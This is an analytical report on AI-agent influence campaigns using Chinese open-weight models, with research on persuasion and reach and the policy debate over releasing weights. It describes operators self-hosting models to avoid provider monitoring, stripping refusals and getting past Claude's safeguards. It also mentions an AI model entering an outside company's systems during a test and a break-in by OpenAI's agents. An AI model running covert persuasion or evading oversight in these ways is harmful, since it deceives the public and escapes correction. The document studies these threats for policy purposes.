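Operators also combine tools. Storm-2035, an Iranian network, uses "creator" accounts with detailed backstories and "amplifier" accounts that react to their posts. It stayed active after Meta took action against it in early 2026. OpenAI had caught it using ChatGPT to write for different personas in different languages, and Recorded Future traced at least one persona's picture to an image generator on Freepik. Much of Iran's most visible AI propaganda in 2026 was video, including Lego-style films mocking Donald Trump. A language model such as DeepSeek or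 GLM-5.2 can write the script for such a film but can't produce it.

Some operators may use open-weight and closed language models together. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to polish reports on a campaign, and those reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen. Using both kinds of model makes sense if the operator runs the open-weight one privately for incriminating work and uses the closed one for tasks that look harmless. In that case, the model behind an operator's agents may not be the one the operator likes best.

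### Which explanations fit which campaigns

Freedom from a provider's control could explain all four campaigns, but only if all four operators hosted their models themselves. Chinese developers' lead in open-weight models also applies to all four, since it doesn't depend on where the operator lives. The simplest explanation combines these reasons: the operators wanted a model they could run and alter without supervision, and the best ones happened to be Chinese. This explanation would fail for any campaign that used DeepSeek's own API.

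Deniability could have appealed to every operator, but it does little to explain why they chose Chinese models. Price could also have appealed to all of them, though the savings are uncertain and would have been trivial for a campaign of 35 accounts. Access is a plausible reason only for the two state-backed campaigns, and a preference for domestic products only for the Chinese one. Weak safeguards are a documented reason only for IntelEye, and only if Sellek's account is true.

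The operators may also not have given the choice much thought. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST, and the House committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy. A programmer building any kind of agent in early 2026 had a good chance of trying one of these models. Some operators may have picked one because they already knew how to use it.

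## How much did open-weight models add to what operators could already do?

People ran networks of fake accounts long before language models existed, and state-backed operators have since used closed models too, so open-weight models can't be credited with everything the four campaigns did. **Marginal risk** is the harm a technology adds beyond what was already possible without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) provides a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models.

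The answer depends on the comparison. If H is the harm an operator can do, then

H(open) − H(no AI) = [H(closed) − H(no AI)] + [H(open) − H(closed)]

The gain from having a language model at all is separate from the extra gain from having an open-weight one. AI companies usually write about the first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for example, defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Uplift in this sense can be large even if a closed model would have served the campaign just as well.

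### Applying the framework

The first of the framework's six steps is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In these campaigns, the attackers are two state-backed groups and two companies, all of which can pay staff. Cheap automation is worth less to them than to a lone activist, who couldn't run a thousand accounts without it.

Even without open-weight models, operators had people and closed models. A ChatGPT user's reports described 300 operators in one Chinese province. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, Bloomberg, October 2026) reported that US adversaries had been planning large propaganda campaigns with ChatGPT and Claude. The main defences were the platforms' own detection and API-level monitoring, and self-hosting a model avoids only the monitoring.

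The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people get past API safeguards too. The French network that used Claude got past them for weeks. Self-hosting removes monitoring that was already imperfect, so operators gain less from it than they would if the monitoring always worked.

The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk and to identify what the analysis assumes. For these campaigns, the biggest assumption is that the operators hosted their models themselves. Where they didn't, the published weights may have added very little.

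Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on disinformation didn't cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare open-weight models systematically with existing tools and closed models. No public account of the four campaigns makes this comparison either. The best available substitute is research on whether a model helps operators produce more content, make it more persuasive or distribute it better.

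### The amount of content

Older bot farms needed a lot of labour, and their repetitive behaviour made them easier to detect, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Suppose an operation wants 1,000 accounts to post 10 comments each per day. If a person needs two minutes to read a post, write a reply and switch accounts, they can publish 240 comments in an eight-hour day, so the operation needs 42 people. If a language model writes the replies and a person takes 20 seconds to check and publish each one, the operation needs 7 people. If agents do everything, one person might be enough to supervise them.

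The times are guesses, but they help separate the causes. Any capable language model could reduce the staff from 42 to 7. Getting from 7 to 1 takes agent software, which also works with closed models, as the MEK-linked operation on Claude showed. Neither step requires open weights. US officials and security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that the operators had increased speed and scale "beyond what people could easily achieve", but they were comparing the operators with human labour, not with closed models.

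Small models can do the writing for an influence campaign. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four that run on ordinary hardware, including Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model replied to 180 Reddit discussions as each of eight personas, such as a sarcastic and aggressive far-right commenter. It replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which made 11,520 replies across the four models. The Qwen model then scored how well each reply fitted its persona. The results depended more on the persona than on the model, which suggests that an operator wouldn't lose much by using a small one.

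However, Qwen graded its own replies along with the others, and no human raters checked the scores. Olejnik also concludes that influence operations can now run "end-to-end on commodity hardware", but his experiment covered only the writing, not opening accounts or finding readers.

Some evidence also comes from a real operation, a Russian-linked propaganda site that adopted generative AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda*. The site published more articles after the change, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, according to a summary in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026).

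Researchers disagree about whether operators generally use AI to produce more. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production in the cases they examined, although experts had expected it to make influence operations more sophisticated. Two Six Technologies found nearly the opposite on X, where pro-Russia and pro-China fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russia accounts and doubled for the pro-China ones, and the median number of languages used by pro-Russia accounts rose from two to six. The company concludes that operators are probably using AI for quality instead of volume, and that they aren't widely using agents to create accounts.

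Two Six Technologies, a contractor, published these findings as a summary of a longer report that it supplies on request. Its analysts combined their own judgment with machine learning to find accounts that share pro-Russia or pro-China content, don't disclose a link to either government, and are either automated or posing as someone else. They looked only at accounts on X that persist over time. They left out accounts made to spread a single story and "deep cover" accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine.

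These exclusions mean the study could have missed a new agent-run campaign entirely. An agent that poses as an American student and argues only about immigration would count as deep cover, as would one that comments only on an Israeli election. The study is still good evidence about established Russian and Chinese networks. Both findings could also be true, since an operator can make more videos and articles while posting less often on X.

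### How persuasive the content is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

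The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When the researchers told a model to focus on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told it to be persuasive. Many of the models' claims were wrong, and the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

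Model size mattered moderately, with each tenfold increase in training computation associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 280 times as much computation to train as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On that trend, GPT-4.5 would be about 3.9 points ahead (1.59 × log₁₀(280)).

The researchers closed most of this gap by training a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the small Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama and a larger open-weight model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced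 no significant improvement.

This is weaker evidence than is often assumed that anyone with a laptop can match a leading closed model, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's API. An operator who wanted to avoid every provider would have to build an open-weight reward model. That seems feasible, but they would also need many thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which would be hard to collect on X because people there don't fill in surveys after arguments.

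The newest experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested only closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, so they don't settle how open-weight models compare with today's closed ones. AI competed with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6.

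In this study, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, about 55 words every 92 seconds, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent that comments from fake accounts is usually limited to short messages too, so it probably can't use the AI's main advantage. It may still argue as well as a very good debater, and most troll farms can't hire people that skilled.

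The agent also has to hold someone's attention. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it, but participants were paid to take part, while most people on Instagram can scroll past.

The AI's effect in the 2026 study also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. They point out that exposure to content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so audience size can matter more than the quality of the argument in mass persuasion.

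### Who sees it

A campaign's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change per person. Raising a model's effect from 6 points to 9 therefore has about the same effect as reaching 50% more people. Fake accounts differ in reach by far more than 50%, since some have tens of thousands of followers and many have almost none.

Ben Nimmo, who now leads investigations at OpenAI, devised a way to grade this spread in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* has six categories:

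| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

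Most AI-assisted operations score low because a model can't supply an audience for what it writes. A thousand new accounts start with no followers, and they can reach Category 2 just by posting on two platforms. To reach Category 4, an operator has to get a journalist or editor to publish its material. The Iranian accounts that Meta removed tried this with direct messages and failed.

The typical account in Two Six Technologies' study got one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russia accounts did much better, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 engagements per post. They wrote much of the original material that the rest of the network passed on. Some of their likes came from other fake accounts, but many were real. IntelEye's co-founder admitted that its agents weren't very successful, so they seem to have been closer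 to the typical account.

Operations that spread further have usually used an audience someone else had built. The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" placed articles in real news outlets. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 uses social media influencers, as Clemson University researchers explain in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over a year and a half. One was that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

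Hardly anyone had used "Cartier" and "Zelenskyy" in the same post before, so the researchers could count how many posts about him on X contained "Cartier" before and after the story appeared. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of the discussion of Zelenskyy in the following week. The researchers think the aim was to change what people talked about, whether or not it changed their beliefs. A keyword count also includes people who mocked the story, and the 11 stories were well-documented cases, so less successful ones may be missing. Even so, 8% is far more than the four AI-agent campaigns are known to have achieved, and Storm-1516 reached that figure through influencers who already had followers.

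AI tools may give influence campaigns another way to spread their claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russian-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Because the tools belonged to those companies, this part of the distribution did not depend on whether the operators used an open-weight model.

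The Breakout Scale also misses some kinds of influence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns designed to go viral but not those that build relationships or slowly join a community. An agent that spends six months befriending 20 local activists might stay in Category 1 and still matter. On this view, scores are low partly because the scale doesn't measure this kind of influence.

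### Could coordinated agents change the threat?

DiResta, writing in Lawfare on 5 October, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Her opening examples are propagandists using Claude, so the gains in production she describes don't depend on open weights.

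Others worry more about what agents could do together. Kyle Crichton told The New York Times that the danger goes beyond scale because agents can also pass for human users, according to The Jerusalem Post. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) develop this argument further in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

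In their account, a swarm can influence readers even if no single comment is persuasive, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. If 200 apparently unrelated neighbours complain about the same election official, a reader may conclude that the complaint is widespread. A swarm could also harass a journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous, which would do harm even if nobody changed their mind.

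Influence campaigns run by AI agents might work even though earlier campaigns failed. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts by hand. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the campaign failed partly because human operators were expensive and slow. Agents could test thousands of messages and copy the ones that worked.

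Larger networks could learn faster. Suppose one wording gets a reaction on 2% of posts and another on 3%. To tell them apart reliably, an operator needs about 3,800 posts of each.* At 10 posts per account per day, an operator with a thousand accounts would have the answer within a day, but one with 35 accounts would need about three weeks. So a large agent-run network could improve quickly even if its first attempts were poor, as long as it measured reactions from real people.

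*This uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and 80% power: 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01².

Much of the argument is still a forecast. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates how agents might coordinate in an information operation, but a simulation can't show how real users would respond. In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to share the work at first, with people supplying judgment, local knowledge and trusted accounts.

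They also describe four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to produce content, and at the second, they direct a set of coordinated fake personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The officials' description of the newspaper's campaigns suggests the second or third level. IntelEye's agents ran accounts and left comments, but nothing public indicates that they learned from the response.

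A swarm could run on a closed model, but it might benefit more from self-hosting than a short campaign would. If an agent needs a year to win people's trust, an API provider has a year to notice it. If the provider had a 10% chance of catching the operation each month, the operation would have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of lasting the year. Self-hosting removes that risk. Nobody outside the companies knows the real detection rate, so this advantage could be large or trivial.

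### What evidence would decide it?

If distribution is the main obstacle, agents should get about as little attention from real people as earlier cheap fake accounts did. If the swarm argument is right, engagement should grow as agents gain experience, and wordings that work on one account should spread to others. Platforms could test both predictions with their records of removed accounts, as long as they separated reactions by real users from reactions by other fake accounts.

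SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by measuring changes in behaviour against what would have happened otherwise, so engagement alone wouldn't be enough. A platform could compare what real users wrote after agents joined a discussion with what they wrote in similar discussions that agents didn't join. The Clemson method would be harder to apply, because an agent that joins an existing argument about immigration doesn't introduce a telltale word like "Cartier".

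To measure what open weights added, researchers would need to compare similarly skilled operators using closed and self-hosted models, and see whose operations lasted longer and reached more people. The best cases would be operators who switched from closed to self-hosted models after a refusal or a ban. The Chinese user behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi may be one, since the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The user could have turned to DeepSeek or Qwen, or relied on the 300 people in the user's province.

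## How did the report enter the debate over releasing model weights?

The newspaper's story seems to have had very little influence on the debate over releasing model weights. No lawmaker, government official or AI company appears to have cited it publicly as a reason for or against restricting open-weight models. Somebody may have raised it in a hearing or a private briefing without attracting attention. But the main proposals of autumn 2026 had other causes, and most were under way before the story came out.

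### Reactions after 18 September

The clearest link between the campaigns and the release of weights is Kyle Chan's remark in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* that no company can shut down an open model on private hardware. The remark describes a property of these models and doesn't call for restricting them. Chan was already part of the policy debate. In April, at a House Select Committee on China hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan (2026) testified that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence.

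People who discussed influence operations in the following weeks often cited closed models, as DiResta did. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Drozdiak that AI tools help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat". The tools named in Drozdiak's article are also closed models, as is the model used in the high-impact campaigns that Johnson reported on 8 October. People following the news that month had at least as much reason to worry about closed models as about open ones.

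*Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 October that senior Democrats wanted social media companies and AI developers to, among other things, strengthen their safeguards against foreign influence campaigns. The newspaper's story may have been one of their reasons. But stronger safeguards would do little to prevent misuse of a downloaded model, because an operator can remove them.

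The worry about self-hosting was also old by then. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (February 2025) warned that operations would be harder to detect as locally run models improved. After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that anyone could now use a free, capable model to copy Russia's methods of mass-producing propaganda. Its author called for new institutions to detect and trace foreign synthetic content, not for limits on release.

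Three political events came soon enough after the story to look like responses to it:

- On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.
- On 1 October two members of Congress introduced a bill against Chinese models in government. The idea wasn't new. SecurityWeek had covered an earlier bipartisan bill to ban Chinese AI systems from the federal government.
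- On 20 November two House committees published their joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They had opened that investigation in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and it focused on where the models come from, how developers train them and how companies around the world acquire them.

### American policy before the story

The US government had considered restricting open weights before and decided against it. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence of marginal risk didn't yet justify restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that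 it would rescind the rule. In its AI Action Plan that July, it encouraged open-weight models, which it considered geostrategically valuable, and let each developer decide whether to publish weights.

Chinese progress put this policy under pressure in the summer of 2026. The Washington Examiner op-ed *China blows past America on AI* (27 July 2026) says that the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led the White House and Congress to consider proposals to ban or severely limit such models. Silicon Valley mostly objected. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds that some officials had suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against this. By his account the campaign went well, and the administration's new voluntary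 safety review apparently leaves out all open-weight models, American and Chinese.

Meanwhile, the government was stricter with closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. A similar order could not have disabled the copies of DeepSeek V4 that people had already downloaded. Khawam still thinks export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points.

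### Proposals in Congress

In mid-October, the United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The government also hadn't added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). (Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons.) Congress was working mainly on what the government itself may buy.

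The bill of 1 October is the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also bar software built on those models, which could prevent agencies from buying some well-known American products. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

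Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, and also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, distillation, compression or merging. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone, and a developer who doesn't want to disclose a model's origin can rename it.

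Other measures target Chinese developers. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill from April that could lead to sanctions on companies that copy American models. On 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in countries including China and Iran must now identify their end users. The main purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models on rented chips.

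None of these proposals would prohibit publishing or downloading weights. A ban on federal purchases would affect an American software company that sells to the Pentagon, but not an Iranian propagandist, who has no federal contracts.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, but it doesn't forbid them to publish weights. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, so a company such as Alibaba, which uses different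 licences for different models, may be exempt for some models and not for others.

This relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the training computation is

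C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C was about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights per token. It would have needed some 556 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 15 times what Alibaba reported for the previous generation, Qwen3. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or its number of users. But a model just large enough to write comments for fake accounts would normally escape the stricter duties.

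The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model could comply only by taking down its own download page. CFG, the European think tank, concludes more generally that current rules aren't equipped for models that developers can't recall.

### Is it pointless to regulate a file that anyone can copy?

Supporters of limits point out that when an operator self-hosts a model, no provider monitors the requests, the operator can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back. Opponents use some of the same facts to argue that regulation would be futile, because if anyone can strip out a model's refusals within minutes, a safety review tests a version that bad actors won't use.

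MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects this reasoning. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants all powerful models to face the same mandatory reviews. He cites Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed, and it got into an outside company's systems during a test. He sees no reason to exempt the new version from testing just because Meta has made a different business decision about its weights.

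He also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models through distillation or further training. This comparison is weaker than he suggests. Distillation produces a new model and leaves the original's safeguards in place. Customers who train a closed model further usually do so on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect the training data and delete the result. A better argument for reviews is that they can measure what a model can do, which matters even if somebody later removes its refusals. Measuring ability is more useful for some dangers than for others. A review might find that one model can help make a pathogen and another can't, but nearly every current language model can write a convincing comment about immigration, so a review for that ability would fail almost all of them or none.

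MacCarthy would also ban models that fail review. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate users, because people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child pornography even though they can't stop every criminal. He adds that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face and run them on clouds like Amazon's, and that American law can reach both.

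A ban would probably deter ordinary companies, and it might deter a firm like IntelEye if the firm's own government adopted one. It would be less likely to deter state-backed groups in Iran or China. MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach foreign companies and customers, so he proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cooperating on influence operations would be much harder, since US officials accuse China of running one of these campaigns.

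Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a case against export controls on open models, on the grounds that the controls would destroy open access by making developers check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel look for a compromise. They accept that the risks are significant and propose to reduce them through technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society. Their proposal depends partly on tamper-resistant safeguards, which researchers can't yet build reliably.

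### What limits would cost

Independent research is a strong argument for open weights, and some of the evidence about the models in these campaigns came from such research. CAISI could test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own machines, without their filters, because it could download the weights. An outside researcher who studies a closed model needs the company's permission, and the company can change the model between tests. Companies could give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights, but then they would be choosing who examines their models.

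Open models also have defensive uses. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points to Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model running on its own systems to analyse July's break-in by OpenAI's agents. A closed-model provider could solve the problem of refusals by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, but the victim would still have to send stolen passwords and attack data to another company.

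The Atlantic Council uses the case to argue for neutrality, the principle that the law should treat different kinds of technology evenly. It asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on local servers, or to a version improved by an American startup. The Senate's definition of "derivative models" is one attempt to answer such questions for the Defense Department. Applying a similar definition to the whole economy would be much harder.

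Another essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will build on whatever open models exist. If the United States shut down its own open-weight development, the essay argues, they would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress probably wouldn't slow.

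Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models. He expects a world dominated by open-weight models to end with the state providing AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. It favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Ball's argument is about who will pay for future models, and does not depend on whether anyone has used DeepSeek for propaganda.

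Releasing model weights makes power less concentrated, but it also makes influence operations harder to stop. When a few companies run all the capable models, they can stop more propaganda, but they also decide who loses access. After a wide release, they can no longer make that decision, and operators like those behind the Iranian campaign can use the models as freely as everyone else.

The newspaper's story is especially weak evidence for limiting American models. The officials said all four campaigns used Chinese models, and American rules on releasing weights wouldn't have applied to the companies that released them. The story would support a broader argument against releasing weights if investigators found that similar campaigns couldn't have run on closed models, but nobody has provided evidence of that.

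### Would better American open models help?

Some American politicians want to compete with Chinese models instead of banning them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked the administration to offer incentives for developing open-weight models in the United States, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*. He also wants to make it harder for Chinese developers to use American chips. The House Select Committee on China and its partner committee examined whether American companies must choose between expensive US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

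Private companies are working on such alternatives. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing deeper involvement.

This approach addresses American dependence on China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese models spread through open release and low prices, that the resulting dependence gives the Communist Party leverage, and that the models carry security weaknesses and the party's ideology into other countries' systems. The newspaper's story raises a separate concern. A Chinese model may give its users a slanted answer about Taiwan, but the operators of these campaigns chose the slant themselves and used the model to spread it.

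Better American models would not reduce the second problem and could slightly worsen it by giving operators more models to choose from. Operators have shown interest in American weights before. In the February 2025 case that Axios described, the suspected Chinese users of ChatGPT referred to both DeepSeek and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. An American developer might put stronger safeguards in its models, but after publishing the weights it would face the same difficulties as DeepSeek.

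### China's position and its draft export controls

Chinese leaders present openness as a way to share the benefits of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with poorer countries. American supporters of open models make a similar argument about concentrated power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more practical reasons for openness in a 2024 interview. He said keeping a model closed gives its owner only a temporary advantage, and that publishing wins respect and helps attract talented people.

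According to Luong's paper, most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. This benefits China by bringing in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. The strategy can serve China's industrial policy and also help a university in Kenya that couldn't afford a closed American model.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports.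 The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption means these controls wouldn't cover the models in the newspaper's story, because DeepSeek and others had already published them. It is less certain whether the controls would cover future releases. If the final rules require even a simplified licence before a company publishes a powerful new model, the Chinese government could delay or refuse its release, which the US government can't do to a Chinese developer. But the Chinese government would decide what counts as misuse, and it seems unlikely to withhold a model because it might help with propaganda against the United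 States.

No public evidence connects the draft with the campaigns. It fits better into the rivalry over technology, in which both governments are restricting exports.

### Did Chinese laboratories copy Claude?

Much of the pressure for American restrictions comes from a different accusation, that Chinese developers built their models partly by copying closed American ones. In this method, called distillation, developers send a closed model a very large number of questions and train a new model on the answers. Records of the closed model's reasoning are especially useful because they can teach the new model how to work through a problem as well as what to answer.

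In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) made similar allegations in April. The joint House investigation began later that month amid concern about distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, Kelley (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation in September, ten days before the newspaper's story.

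Anthropic returned to the subject in October and described its countermeasures, which Zhou summarises. The company stopped users from editing the history of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. It also trained a two-stage system to detect mass copying, reduced the quotas of suspicious customers and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company says this cut the reasoning text that could be extracted by 90% to 99%, and that the system's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to customers, up to 1,000 of every million innocent customers could come under suspicion. Anthropic admits that the measures may disrupt legitimate users.

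The accused laboratories have said little in public, and no detailed reply to the October charge has emerged. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion about OpenAI's models in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It said that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers those models had written. So a Chinese model that sounds like ChatGPT, or says it is ChatGPT, may have picked this up from the web without its developer deliberately copying anything.

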